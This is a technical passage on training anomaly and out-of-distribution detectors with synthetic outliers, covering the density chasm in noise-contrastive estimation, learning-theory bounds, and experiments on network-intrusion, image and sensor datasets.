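The telescoping method fills the gap between data and noise with intermediate datasets. It blends data points with noise points in gradually changing proportions, trains classifiers to separate each dataset from the next, and multiplies the estimated density ratios. In the one-dimensional example, it did better with 100 samples than a single classifier did with 100,000.

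They then tried both methods on MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. They fitted three kinds of noise to the images, from a simple Gaussian to a neural density model, and used each to learn a density for the digits. The table gives the results in bits per dimension, where lower is better. The ranges come from different ways of estimating the same figure.

| Noise | Noise alone | Single classifier | Telescoping |
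|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 2.01 | 1.96–2.01 | 1.35–1.39 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.40 | 1.33–1.48 | 1.22–1.24 |
| Neural density model | 1.12 | 1.09–1.10 | 1.09 |

With Gaussian noise, the single classifier improved very little on the noise model. The telescoping method, using the same noise and images, achieved an improvement of 0.66 bits per dimension, or roughly 360 nats per image. With the neural density model, whose samples look much more like digits, the two methods performed about equally. Since the number of pixels was the same throughout, the MNIST result suggests that the single classifier failed because of the distance between the noise and the data.

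Small mismatches in each coordinate can also combine into a large gap. *Pitfalls of Gaussians as a noise distribution in NCE* (Lee, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2022) studies Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the data. In its example, each coordinate of the data has a distribution with a flatter top and thinner tails than a Gaussian. The overlap between data and noise in one coordinate is 0.99, where 1 means the distributions are identical. The overlaps multiply across coordinates, which leaves about 0.39 in 100 dimensions and 0.00007 in 1,000.

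They proved that the squared error of the estimated parameters then grows exponentially with the dimension for a fixed, large number of samples. Simulations with 500 data points and 500 noise points, in 70 to 120 dimensions, agreed with the proof. The error grows because only the region where both densities are appreciable helps determine the estimate. A better optimiser can't fix this, although it can fix the flat loss that Liu and colleagues analysed.

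Gutmann and Hyvärinen had reported a more encouraging result for noise with the same covariance as the data. In 10 to 80 dimensions, their errors stayed within about two to four times those of maximum likelihood, the standard method, as long as the number of noise points per data point grew in proportion to the dimension. The two results are compatible because the data distributions differ, and the simulations that show exponential growth kept the ratio of noise to data fixed. An exponential effect can also be hard to see at 80 dimensions when the per-coordinate overlap is close to 1. In both studies, the learner was given the form of the density and the noise was already close to the data, so neither result shows how many uniform outliers a detector would need.

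However, the best noise differs from the data. For estimating the variance of a one-dimensional Gaussian, Chehab and colleagues found that the best Gaussian noise has 3.84 times the variance of the data. *Optimizing the Noise in Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) extends this result to models whose normalising constant is also unknown. But noise that suits one coordinate may be too distant for many. With 3.84 times the variance in each of 100 independent coordinates, the divergence between data and noise is about 30 nats, which is beyond the range where Rhodes and colleagues found single classifiers reliable.

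Researchers are still working on the density chasm. Liu (2026), in *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields*, notes that samples from one of two distant distributions give little information about the other, and lists intermediate distributions among the current remedies. *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) also follows a path of intermediate distributions, and mainly aims to reduce the computation. The new estimator in *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) may still perform poorly when the two distributions do not overlap.

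Another option is to estimate a bounded ratio. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) divides the data density by the average of the data and noise densities instead of by the noise density alone. This relative ratio never exceeds 2, and its estimates are more stable. But it equals twice the probability of "normal" from a classifier trained on equal numbers of normal and noise points, so it is as poorly determined as that classifier in the gap between normal data and distant outliers.

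These experiments are harder than anomaly detection because they require estimating the ratio itself, which a detector doesn't need. In the 100-dimensional example, any score that steadily decreases as the squared radius grows ranks inputs perfectly, even if its estimates of the ratio are wrong by a factor of 10^50. But a detector still needs a threshold, and the uniform outliers give little information about where to set it. A ranking can also be nearly perfect on uniform outliers and useless on other outliers, as the detector that ignores half the coordinates shows.

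### What distant outliers contribute

Distant outliers do ensure that remote regions have a label. Gutmann and Hyvärinen proved that, given unlimited data, noise-contrastive estimation finds the right density if there is noise wherever there are data. Where there are data but no noise, the method cannot recover the density. For example, if all the data are positive numbers and all the noise points are negative, the classifier can separate them perfectly without learning how the positive numbers are distributed.

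Uniform outliers rule out boundaries that accept a substantial part of the box. For example, a flat boundary that accepts a tenth of the box's volume would misclassify about 1,000 of 10,000 uniform outliers, and training would correct it. Local methods benefit most, because they have no basis for rejecting a remote input without a training outlier near it. The network in the two-dimensional demonstration did not need distant outliers, but another network might not extrapolate in the same way.

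Adding distant outliers can also do harm. Cribeiro-Ramallo, Arzamasov and Böhm (2024), in *Efficient Generation of Hidden Outliers for Improved Outlier Detection*, warn that the boundary gets worse if artificial outliers are too far from the normal data or too numerous. Suppose a developer has 100 outliers near the boundary and adds 9,900 distant ones while keeping the total weight of the outliers fixed. Each nearby outlier then has a hundredth of its former weight, while the normal points around it keep theirs. Where normal points and outliers overlap, the ideal boundary therefore moves outward, and the detector accepts more of the outliers that are hardest to tell from normal data.

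## What does learning theory predict, and why do some detectors beat it?

The calculations in 100 dimensions assumed that the normal data were Gaussian, but learning theory's prediction applies to any normal data with a smooth enough density. Zhou and colleagues proved an error bound for neural networks trained on normal data and uniform outliers, and Lau and colleagues extended it to training sets that also contain some known real outliers. Under this bound, the number of examples needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows exponentially with the dimension. Yet both groups built useful detectors for data with hundreds of coordinates, using about one uniform outlier for each real training point.

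### The theorem

The bound applies to the excess error, which is the trained classifier's error rate minus that of the ideal classifier. In the example on the line, the trained classifier had an error rate of about 22% and the ideal one 20%, so the excess error was about 2 percentage points. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the theorem states that with high probability the excess error is at most

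n^(−α(q+1) / (d + α(q+2)))

The symbols have these meanings:

- n is the number of normal points or the number of synthetic outliers, whichever is smaller. In the version by Lau and colleagues, the known real outliers count as a third sample.
- d is the ambient dimension.
- α measures how smooth the normal density is. With α = 1, the density cannot change faster than some fixed slope, and higher values also limit its finer bends.
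- q, the noise exponent, measures how few points are close calls. The share of points whose probability of being normal lies within t of 1/2 must be at most a constant times t^q.

The error falls faster when the density is smooth and few points have a density near the threshold. It falls more slowly in high dimensions, because d is in the denominator of the exponent.

A rough count shows why d appears in the exponent. Suppose α = 1 and each axis is divided into K parts, giving K^d cells. The density can rise or fall by about 1/K within each cell, independently of the other cells. The proportion of normal points among m training points in a cell fluctuates by about 1/√m, so detecting a change of 1/K takes about K² points per cell, or about K^(d+2) points for the whole box. With K = 10, that is 100 points in each of 10^d cells. This is more than a cover would need, because the learner has to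 compare densities in every cell.

Zhou and colleagues describe their rate as minimax optimal, meaning that no method can guarantee a better rate for every density that meets the assumptions. They rely on a general result from *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers under the margin condition* (Audibert and Tsybakov, 2007), which derived rates for classifiers of this kind and proved matching lower bounds. In ordinary classification, however, the learner knows neither class's distribution, whereas a developer knows exactly how the uniform outliers are distributed. This knowledge might allow a slightly better exponent, but the exponent would still depend on the dimension because the developer has to learn the density of the normal data in every cell.

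The noise exponent q can't be large enough to avoid the slow rate either. Zhou and colleagues point out that the rate approaches 1/n in any dimension as q grows without limit, but q can be at most 1 when the outliers fill the whole box and α is at least 1. The density then has a limited slope and can't jump across the threshold, so there must be a band on each side of the boundary where the density is close to the threshold. Uniform outliers land in this band as they do everywhere else, and its volume shrinks only in proportion to t.

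### From error rate to boundary

A developer cares less about the error rate than about where the boundary lies. Zhou and colleagues use a result by Steinwart and colleagues to get from one to the other. If the region error is the volume on which the accepted region differs from the true normal region, then

region error ≤ c · (excess error)^(q/(q+1))

where c is a constant. With q = 1, the exponent is 1/2, so the region error can be as large as a constant times the square root of the excess error.

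The square root arises because a small shift in the boundary adds very little excess error. Suppose the density crosses the threshold at a steady slope and the classifier puts the boundary a distance δ too far out. The misclassified strip has a volume proportional to δ. Normal data and outliers are almost equally common in the strip, so misclassifying a point there adds little excess error, and the amount grows in proportion to the point's distance from the true boundary. The total excess error is therefore proportional to δ². If the constant is 1, a classifier with an excess error of 0.01 may misclassify a tenth of the box's volume.

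Combining this inequality with the theorem gives the rate for the region error, n^(−αq/(d + α(q+2))). For α = q = 1, the excess error shrinks like n^(−2/(d+3)) and the region error like n^(−1/(d+3)). The table shows by what factor n must grow to cut each error to a tenth, ignoring constants and logarithms:

| Dimensions | Growth in n to cut the excess error tenfold | Growth in n to cut the region error tenfold |
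|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 3 million | 10^13 |
| 30 | 10^16.5 | 10^33 |
| 119 | 10^61 | 10^122 |
| 384 | 10^193 | 10^387 |

One of Zhou and colleagues' datasets has 119 coordinates, and language models often summarise a sentence as a list of 384 numbers. In 119 dimensions, ten times as much data would lower the bound on the excess error by less than 4%.

Because n is the smaller of the two sample sizes, extra synthetic outliers cannot make up for scarce normal data. A developer with 1,000 normal points and a million uniform outliers still has n = 1,000. The developer already knows how the uniform outliers are distributed but not the density of the normal data, and more outliers add no information about that density. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a developer should generate at least as many outliers as normal points, and that generating more does not improve the rate.

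The theorem is also hard to apply because of the sizes it requires. Its network must have a capacity, N, of at least e^d, and the proof lets N grow only slightly more slowly than n. With α = q = 1, n must therefore be at least e^(d+3), which is about 440,000 in 10 dimensions and 10^53 in 119. The layers may be up to 6(d+1)·N units wide, which is more than 10^54 in 119 dimensions. Zhou and colleagues' experiments used 53,875 normal points and a network 500 units wide.

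The logarithms are large too. For 53,875 points of each kind, they divide the sample size by about 14,000, leaving an effective n of about 4. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about the detectors Zhou and colleagues built, so the detectors' success doesn't contradict it.

### A small error can hide a bad boundary

The theorem measures the region error as a share of the whole box, and in high dimensions the normal region is only a tiny share of that box. In the 100-dimensional Gaussian example, the ideal boundary was a sphere of squared radius 277. A sphere of squared radius 500 accepts about one uniform outlier in a million, so its region error is about 0.000001 and its excess error about half that, but it misses the fault that doubles every coordinate.

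A detector that rejects everything would have an even smaller region error in this example, because the true normal region fills less than 3 parts in 10^18 of the box. But its excess error would be close to 50%, because it misclassifies all the normal data. So a small region error alone guarantees little about a detector in high dimensions.

This helps explain an experiment that Zhou and colleagues present as support for their theorem. They increased the number of normal points and uniform outliers together, from 2 of each to the full dataset, and tested the network on fresh points of both kinds in 119 dimensions. Its accuracy levelled off as the samples grew. If the excess error had fallen only as fast as the bound, ten times as much data would have made almost no difference. The quick improvement suggests that normal traffic and uniform noise are easy to separate, as they were in the Gaussian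 example, but it doesn't show where the network put the boundary.

### Clean labels are not coverage

Sipple argued instead that more dimensions help a detector trained on random outliers, because the outliers then rarely fall among the normal data. Every outlier that does is a mislabelled example, and a classifier learns better from accurate labels.

His argument starts with normal data that fill a box, and it extends each edge by a margin δ at both ends to form a larger box for the outliers. The chance that a random outlier is mislabelled is the volume of the inner box divided by that of the outer one. Sipple printed this ratio upside down, which would make the probability greater than 1, but his conclusion holds for the correct ratio. With inner edges of length 1 and his margin of 0.05, the chance is (1/1.1)^d:

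| Dimensions | Share of random outliers inside the inner box |
|---|---|
| 4 | 68% |
| 36 | 3% |
| 119 | 0.001% |

He chose a box because any other shape with the same extent takes up even less of the outer volume. Tax and Duin had used the same pair of cubes, one 10% larger than the other, to illustrate why uniform outliers stop being useful. Both conclusions hold because random outliers fall farther from the normal region as the dimension grows. This makes their labels more accurate but leaves fewer of them near the boundary.

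Outliers can all be labeled correctly and still cover very little of the space. Ten thousand copies of one remote point would have the right label but mark only one location. Sipple's argument shows that a classifier won't receive many contradictory examples. He would also need outliers close enough to the boundary to locate it, or some reason to expect the classifier to extrapolate correctly, to show that the classifier will find the boundary.

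### What Sipple's ratios show

Sipple's experiments provide evidence that good detection doesn't require a cover. The best ratio of uniform outliers to normal points ranged from 30 for the Shuttle dataset, which has 9 coordinates, to 60 for the Satellite dataset, which has 36. Satellite is the smaller dataset, so its best ratio required only about 310,000 outliers, compared with about 1.2 million for Shuttle. A grid with two cells per axis has 512 cells in 9 dimensions and 69 billion in 36, so the Satellite outliers reached fewer than one cell in 200,000.

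The detector scored lower on Satellite, with an AUROC of 73% compared with 96% on Shuttle. Dimension may not be the cause, because every other detector Sipple tested also did worse on Satellite, scoring between 51% and 71%. His detectors outperformed the others on artificial data with 4, 8, 16 and 32 dimensions. The normal points in these data came from one to three Gaussian clusters, a simple shape that a classifier may learn without many outliers near the boundary.

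The AUROC also hides some of the ratio's effect on a working detector. If every training point has the same weight, the density threshold is 30 with 30 outliers per normal point and 60 with 60. But the AUROC depends only on the ranking of inputs, and an ideal classifier ranks them by the density of normal data whatever the ratio. This may be why Sipple found equivalent results with different ratios. He also tuned the detectors' settings by AUROC, which requires labelled outliers that most developers lack.

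His main application shows another way a detector can succeed when random outliers don't cover the space. In the office data, a reading is an outlier if the room is colder than the heating setting or warmer than the cooling setting. This definition involves only three of the seven coordinates. If all three temperatures were drawn at random from the same range, five in six uniform outliers would meet it, because only one of the six possible orderings is normal. Adding unrelated coordinates would not change that share. The outliers therefore give ample evidence about this boundary even when they can't cover the space.

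Google uses the method to monitor more than 15,000 devices in 145 buildings, with 4 to 20 measurements per device. Staff call a technician for more than 44% of the device-level anomalies it reports. This is good evidence that uniform outliers work in low dimensions, but it doesn't show whether they work in hundreds of dimensions.

### Does adding more outliers help?

Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of the number of outliers in higher dimensions. They used NSL-KDD, a dataset of network connections, each with 119 coordinates once categories such as the protocol become separate yes-or-no features. They trained a neural network on 53,875 normal connections and an equal number of uniform outliers, then repeated the training with up to 30 times as many outliers.

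They measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and the AUPR averages it over the possible thresholds. A perfect detector scores 100%, and one that guesses scores the share of outliers in the test data. The attacks were attempts to overload a machine (denial of service), gather information about it (probing), break into it from outside (remote access) and gain extra rights on it (privilege escalation).

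| Uniform outliers per normal point | Denial of service | Probing | Remote access | Privilege escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 43.1% | 19.7% | 21.8% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 90.7% | 93.7% | 38.9% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 93.2% | 37.9% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 88.9% | 92.0% | 36.2% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 85.4% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 1.4% |
| 30 | 79.9% | 73.3% | 28.0% | 1.3% |

Zhou and colleagues take this as confirmation that one outlier per normal point is enough, and the scores give no reason to generate more for this network. The theorem implies that extra outliers don't help, but it doesn't predict that they do this much harm. One possible cause is the training procedure, which updates the network after each batch of 1,024 examples. At 30 outliers per normal point, an average batch contains only about 33 normal points, so each update carries little information about them. Results also varied much more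 between runs at high ratios, which suggests less stable training.

The experiment does not test whether a denser set of outliers would help, because even the largest set it used leaves the space practically empty. That set had thirty outliers per normal point, or 1.6 million in total, while a grid with two cells per axis has more than 10^35 cells in 119 dimensions. The experiment also never used fewer outliers than normal points, so it can't confirm the theorem's other prediction, that a shortage of outliers limits accuracy.

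### Results across datasets

The table compares this network with two other detectors that Zhou and colleagues ran. One is their version of Sipple's neural network, with 30 uniform outliers per normal point. The other is Isolation Forest, which uses no synthetic outliers. It splits the data at random until every point is alone and treats points that need few splits as unusual. The scores are again AUPR.

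| Dataset and outlier type | Dimensions | Guessing | Zhou and colleagues, 1 outlier per normal point | Sipple's network, 30 per normal point | Isolation Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid records, overactive | 21 | 2.3% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 17.7% |
| Thyroid records, underactive | 21 | 5.3% | 5.6% | 6.1% | 6.9% |
| Kitsune network traffic, SSDP flood | 115 | 46.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
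| Kitsune network traffic, fuzzing | 115 | 34.8% | 58.2% | 36.0% | 25.4% |
| NSL-KDD, probing | 119 | 19.7% | 93.7% | 28.6% | 92.3% |
| MVTec product images, bottles | 1,024 | 68.3% | 98.2% | 68.3% | 97.7% |
| MVTec product images, hazelnuts | 1,024 | 56.5% | 76.1% | 56.5% | 80.6% |

Sipple's network did slightly better than the newer one in 21 dimensions, which is within the range he had tested. In 1,024 dimensions, it matched guessing exactly in at least eight of the 14 listed product categories, with no variation between runs. A network that gives every input the same score would produce this result. Training may therefore have broken down, so the failure doesn't show that 30 outliers per point are worse than one. The two networks also differ in their layers, loss function and way of drawing outliers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ratio.

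Without any synthetic outliers, Isolation Forest (last column) scored about the same as the newer network in 1,024 dimensions and beat it in six of the 14 product categories. Whatever makes these defects detectable must therefore be present in the normal data and the features.

Lau and colleagues tested a more favourable use of uniform outliers, adding them to known real ones. They added only as many uniform outliers as there were real training points, in up to 1,024 dimensions. This improved detection for 19 of 24 types of outlier that were absent from training.

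A classifier trained only on known outliers may accept a large part of the box because no known outlier lies there, as the blood pressure detector does when it labels very low readings as healthy. A few outliers drawn uniformly from the box are enough to correct an error that large, in any number of dimensions.

### Fewer possible boundaries

The theorem covers every density of a given smoothness, including densities that rise and fall independently in each of K^d cells. A learner restricted to fewer possible boundaries needs fewer examples.

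Suppose a learner chooses from a fixed list of M boundaries. If a boundary accepts more than 1% of the box, each uniform outlier falls outside the accepted region with a probability below 0.99, and all n' outliers do so with a probability below 0.99^n'. The chance that any such boundary on the list rejects every outlier is therefore below M · 0.99^n'. Even for 10^100 boundaries, about 23,000 outliers bring this bound down to 1%.

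The number of outliers in this calculation grows with the logarithm of M, the number of boundaries the learner can produce, and does not depend directly on the dimension. A network with p parameters of 32 bits each can produce at most 2^(32p) boundaries, so the calculated number of outliers grows in proportion to p. But if the boundary can vary independently in K^d cells, M is at least 2^(K^d), and the calculated number again grows exponentially with the dimension d.

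This resolves much of the apparent conflict between the theory and the experiments. The exponential rate comes from requiring a guarantee for every smooth density, while a few thousand outliers can rule out all the grossly oversized regions that a simpler learner might choose. But a region that fills 1% of the box is still far larger than the normal region. Ruling out a boundary that accepts a share v of the box takes about 1/v outliers, which is more than 10^17 for a sphere close to the ideal one in the Gaussian example.

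### Do smooth networks fill the gap?

Training rules out oversized boundaries but leaves many others possible, and the learning method determines which one results. If networks tend to learn simple, smooth boundaries close to the normal data, they can succeed even where the outliers don't determine the boundary.

Experiments by Zhou and colleagues show how much this choice matters. Their network used the hinge loss, which ignores a training point once the classifier labels it correctly by a sufficient margin. Replacing it with the logistic loss, with the same number of uniform outliers per normal point, lowered the AUPR for probing attacks from 93.7% to 73.5%. For remote access, it fell from 38.9% to 11.1%, about half what random guessing would score. They suggest the scores fell because they had chosen the other settings to suit the hinge loss. Whatever the reason, the drop shows that the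 outliers alone did not determine the result.

Limiting the network's complexity helped. Without weight decay, a penalty that keeps the parameters small, the AUPR fell to 88.2% for probing and 30.8% for remote access. Sipple got his best results with a high dropout rate, which switches off many random units during training. Networks that were too narrow also did worse, and a network with 27 layers failed to learn at all.

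These results support the idea that a preference for simple boundaries helps, but they don't show that the preferred boundary is the right one. A simple boundary could just as well lie halfway across the empty gap, as in the Gaussian example, and the training data give no way to tell which boundary is right. Zhou and colleagues had difficulty choosing settings systematically because their classifiers perfectly separated normal validation data from synthetic outliers. Three sizes of Isolation Forest also scored perfectly on that test. Lau and colleagues warn in an appendix that near-perfect scores on synthetic outliers do not carry over to unknown ones.

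### Overfitting to the synthetic outliers

Zhou and colleagues found direct evidence that the boundary was too loose. With the threshold at zero, as in the theory, their network's accuracy on two of the four NSL-KDD attack types fell as they added training data. The network gave the synthetic outliers strongly negative scores, but it gave many attacks positive scores and so classified them as normal.

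They suggest that the network had learned what makes traffic look realistic. Real attacks look largely realistic too, because they use valid protocols and plausible combinations of features. A uniform outlier is a random mixture of values that no computer would produce, so the network can classify all its training examples correctly without learning what distinguishes ordinary traffic from an attack.

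They repaired the detector by raising the threshold until it rejected 5% of held-out normal data. More data then improved accuracy for all four attack types. Setting the threshold this way uses no outliers, so it doesn't matter that distant outliers give little information about where the threshold should be. But the theorem doesn't cover the new boundary, because it guarantees only that the region where the score exceeds zero approaches the normal region. The repaired detector depends on how the network ranks inputs among and near the normal data, where the network has seen almost no outliers.

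With a support vector machine, such a ranking can arise from the normal data alone. If the machine uses a Gaussian kernel, its score is a weighted sum of an input's similarities to the training examples, with positive weights for normal examples and negative weights for outliers. If the kernel is narrow enough, the distant outliers contribute almost nothing near the normal data, so inputs there rank by their similarity to normal examples, much as they would under a density estimate. On the MVTec product images, Zhou and colleagues' support vector machine, also trained against synthetic outliers, scored best in 13 of the 14 listed categories.

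### Good features and easy outliers

Good features probably explain much of the detectors' success. Zhou and colleagues passed each MVTec image through DINOv2, a network that other researchers had trained on a large image collection. They then trained on the 1,024 numbers it produced, called an embedding, instead of on the pixels. If the embeddings of intact bottles lie close together and those of broken ones lie elsewhere, many kinds of detector will separate them. The strong results of Isolation Forest fit this explanation, but Zhou and colleagues did not measure how much the embedding contributes by running a comparison on raw pixels.

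Experts played a similar role for the network data by designing features, such as the number of connections in the past two seconds, to capture known patterns of attack. An attack that floods a machine with requests changes these counts drastically. For the SSDP flood in the Kitsune data, every detector scored at least 98.9%, with or without synthetic outliers. This result is weak evidence of how well uniform outliers locate a boundary, because the attack lies far outside any reasonable boundary.

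The harder attacks leave only indirect traces in the features. In fuzzing, an attacker sends random commands to a web server. This shows mainly in the content of the packets, which the Kitsune features do not include. Zhou and colleagues' network scored 58.2% on fuzzing, while every other detector scored close to guessing or below. Zhou and colleagues suggest that side effects, such as unusual timing or volume, reveal the attack. This result is the best evidence in their experiments that training against uniform outliers can help.

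Even so, the same network barely beat guessing on underactive thyroids, and on defective screws it scored 71.6%, compared with 69.9% for guessing. All the detectors performed at chance on the Kitsune recordings of a video injection attack, and Zhou and colleagues left that attack out of their results. If an attack leaves the measured features unchanged, its points lie inside the normal region, as the shorter straws did in Tax and Duin's third image, so no number of synthetic outliers could expose it.

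## Is it enough to place outliers near the boundary?

Outliers that a network already confidently rejects add almost nothing to its training, so an obvious remedy is to generate harder ones. Lee and colleagues proposed this after their experiment with the two squares. They trained a second network to produce points close to the normal data but in regions of low density, and hoped that the effect of these points "might propagate to the entire out-of-distribution space". For this to work, the generated points have to surround the normal data, and a classifier that is correct near the boundary has to remain correct farther from the data.

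### A generator that aims for the boundary

Lee and colleagues started from a classifier that sorts normal images into classes. Its confidence is the highest probability it gives to any class, and the detector flags images with low confidence. They trained the classifier to minimise

cross-entropy on normal images + β · KL(uniform ‖ prediction) on outliers

Cross-entropy is the usual penalty for giving the correct class a low probability. The second term is the KL divergence between a uniform prediction, which gives every class the same probability, and the classifier's prediction. It is zero when the two match. With two classes, it is about 1.6 nats when the classifier predicts 99% against 1%. The constant β sets the weight of this term.

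The outliers come from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator estimates the probability D that an image is real. In an ordinary GAN, the generator learns to imitate the normal data. Lee and colleagues changed its goal, so that for generated images it minimises

β · KL(uniform ‖ prediction) + log(1 − D)

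The first term falls as the classifier becomes less certain about the images, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign of low density. The second falls as the images look more like normal data. The two terms pull the images in opposite directions, and the best compromise should lie just outside the normal data. Training updates the classifier, the generator and the discriminator in turn.

One test used a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, with scenes from the LSUN dataset as outliers. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, the detector caught 39.1% of the LSUN images, up from 14.0%. For a classifier of house numbers (the SVHN dataset), the share caught rose from 46.3% to 98.9%. These were large gains in 2017, although the CIFAR-10 detector still missed three in five outliers.

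The generator trained on normal data alone, but Lee and colleagues chose β and other settings separately for each outlier dataset, using 1,000 of its images. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, retested the method with settings that did not depend on the test outliers. On CIFAR-10, the method's AUROC was 89.9% for LSUN classrooms and 73.0% for uniform noise, compared with 91.9% and 96.8% for an ordinary classifier. The two classifiers are not directly comparable, because they had different architectures and the one with the generator made twice as many classification errors. Still, the result for uniform noise is no evidence that the generated points improved detection farther from the boundary.

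### Does the generator surround the data?

In a two-dimensional demonstration, Lee and colleagues' generator placed its points around the edges of two clusters. But the classifier had already trained on outliers from a box around the data, so its confidence indicated where outliers should go.

In *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment without this head start. Their normal data formed two round clusters in the plane, and they trained the classifier and the GAN together from scratch. Even after much tuning, the generated points lay close to the clusters but covered only part of the boundary, and they were too alike to improve detection. Neither term of the generator's loss requires the points to spread around the whole boundary. Vernekar and colleagues expect the gaps to be worse in higher dimensions.

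A loss can ask for spread explicitly. Dionelis, Yaghoobi and Tsaftaris (2021), in *Boundary of Distribution Support Generator (BDSG)*, first fit a neural density model to the normal data and then train a generator to minimise the sum of three terms:

1. The density that the model assigns to each generated point. This term moves the points out of the normal region.
2. The distance from each generated point to the nearest training example. This term keeps the points close.
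3. The distance between two of the generator's random inputs, divided by the distance between the resulting points. This term grows when the generator sends different inputs to nearly the same place.

The third term kept the generated points from collapsing onto a few places. In the plane, they formed a boundary around each of two separate clusters, whereas an earlier generator, FenceGAN, had left the boundary incomplete. On handwritten digits, the generated images lay close to the training images, but nobody can inspect a boundary in 784 dimensions for gaps as they can in the plane.

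The design of such generators also limits their coverage. A smooth generator that takes k random numbers as input can only produce points on a surface of at most k dimensions, and Dionelis and colleagues use fewer random numbers than the data have coordinates. For a small colour image, the boundary has 3,071 dimensions, so a generator with, say, 100 inputs can only reach a part of it with at most 100 dimensions, however well its loss spreads the points.

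### Steps off the data surface

*Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019), a second paper from the same group, replaces the GAN with a method that starts from every training image. The method assumes that normal images lie near a low-dimensional surface. A variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, describes each handwritten digit with eight numbers. Small changes to these numbers move the reconstructed image in eight directions along the surface. The other 776 of the 784 directions point away from the surface.

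To make an outlier, they take a training image, choose a random direction among these 776 and move the image 0.1 to 1.0 units that way. They also need outliers that lie on the surface but beyond the normal data, so they find the ellipsoid in the eight-number description that holds 95% of a class's training images, pick points on its edge and reconstruct them as images. They then train the classifier with an extra "reject" class for both kinds of outlier.

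The table gives the share of outliers that each detector missed when it accepted 95% of normal images. The ordinary classifier trained without outliers.

| Normal data | Outliers | Ordinary classifier | Lee and colleagues' generator | Steps off the surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten letters | 28.0% | 31.0% | 1.6% |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 84.5% | 87.4% | 4.1% |
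| Clothing | Random points on a sphere around the data | 97.2% | 99.3% | 0.6% |
| Digits 0 to 4 | Digits 5 to 9 | 18.2% | 21.9% | 23.0% |

In these four tests, the GAN did slightly worse than using no outliers. The new method did far better in three tests and worst in the last. Vernekar and colleagues note that most of their steps off the surface change the background of the image, since that is where normal images vary least. This may explain the last row, because a 7 has the same clean background as a 3. They also chose their settings using one outlier dataset for each kind of normal data, and they tested only greyscale images.

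They estimate that reaching the boundary in effectively all directions would take many outliers per training image, yet a few were enough for these results. By the earlier count for directions within 60°, covering 776 dimensions would take more than 10^48 outliers around each image. The classifier must therefore have inferred the boundary in almost all directions without outliers there.

A detector trained on outliers near the boundary can still accept points far from the normal data, as a variant of the 100-dimensional Gaussian example shows. Suppose the developer places 10,000 outliers in random directions at a squared radius of 160, at the edge of the normal data. The detector that ignores half the coordinates now fails in training, because it accepts practically all of these outliers. But another detector could ignore only the first coordinate, add up the squares of the other 99 and accept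 any total below 140. It would reject about 0.4% of normal points and accept about 3 of the 10,000 outliers, since a random direction rarely has a large share of its squared length in any single coordinate. Its error rate would be about 0.2%, although it would accept a point whose first coordinate is a million. A sphere would make fewer errors, but training could miss so small a difference. Adding more outliers in random directions would leave these percentages unchanged.

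### Does control near the boundary extend outward?

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU networks, a very common kind, generally become highly confident far from the training data, even if they were trained to be unsure near its boundary. A ReLU unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network of such units divides the space into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input.

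Because the regions are convex, a ray from the origin can't leave a region and return to it later, and from some distance on it stays in one region. There, every class score changes at a constant rate. The class with the highest rate eventually has the highest score, its score lead over the others grows without limit, and the confidence approaches 100%. With two classes and a lead that grows by 0.1 per unit of distance, the confidence is 73% when the lead is 1 and 99.995% when it is 10, which is 90 units farther out.

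The result holds along almost every ray, whatever outliers the network trained on, provided only that no two classes have identical rates in the regions that extend to infinity. Ordinary training gives no reason to expect such a tie. Low confidence near the boundary therefore can't continue throughout an unbounded space.

Image pixels run from 0 to 1, so the theorem doesn't apply to images directly. Hein and colleagues tested how much of the problem remains. They multiplied images of uniform noise by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor ranged from 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits to 28 for one trained on house numbers. When they moved the scaled images back into the 0 to 1 range, ordinary networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of them.

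Vernekar and colleagues found the same failure in their two-dimensional example. They trained a classifier with Lee and colleagues' penalty on confidence, using outliers placed tightly around the two clusters. The classifier was still highly confident at many points elsewhere in the square from −50 to 50. When the training outliers filled the whole square, the problem disappeared. In Lee and colleagues' demonstration, however, outliers from the smaller square were enough to keep the network's confidence low out to the edge of the large one. The outcome therefore depends on details such as how far the training outliers extend.

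With a reject class, some class still wins along almost every ray, but it can be the reject class, and a detector that is certain a remote input is an outlier is right. With the same tightly placed outliers, Vernekar and colleagues' classifier with a reject class correctly rejected the outliers across the square. Their method also missed only 0.6% of the outliers on a sphere around the clothing images, which suggests that it can work in 784 dimensions. They offer no guarantee, because the reject class would have to win in every region that extends to infinity, and training examples near the data don't ensure that. Lee and colleagues had got worse results with a reject class than with their penalty, but Vernekar and colleagues suspect that the generator's incomplete coverage was the cause.

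To control a classifier's confidence far from the normal data, Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with noise images and penalised confidence on them. The resulting CIFAR-10 classifier separated fresh noise from normal images with an AUROC of 100%. When they searched around each noise image for the point with the highest confidence, changing every pixel value by up to 0.3, the AUROC fell to 3.2%. Such changes can move an image by nearly 17 units in 3,072 dimensions, while two images of pure uniform noise are about 23 apart. Training had left points of high confidence in the gaps between the outliers, even in the part of the space where the outliers were.

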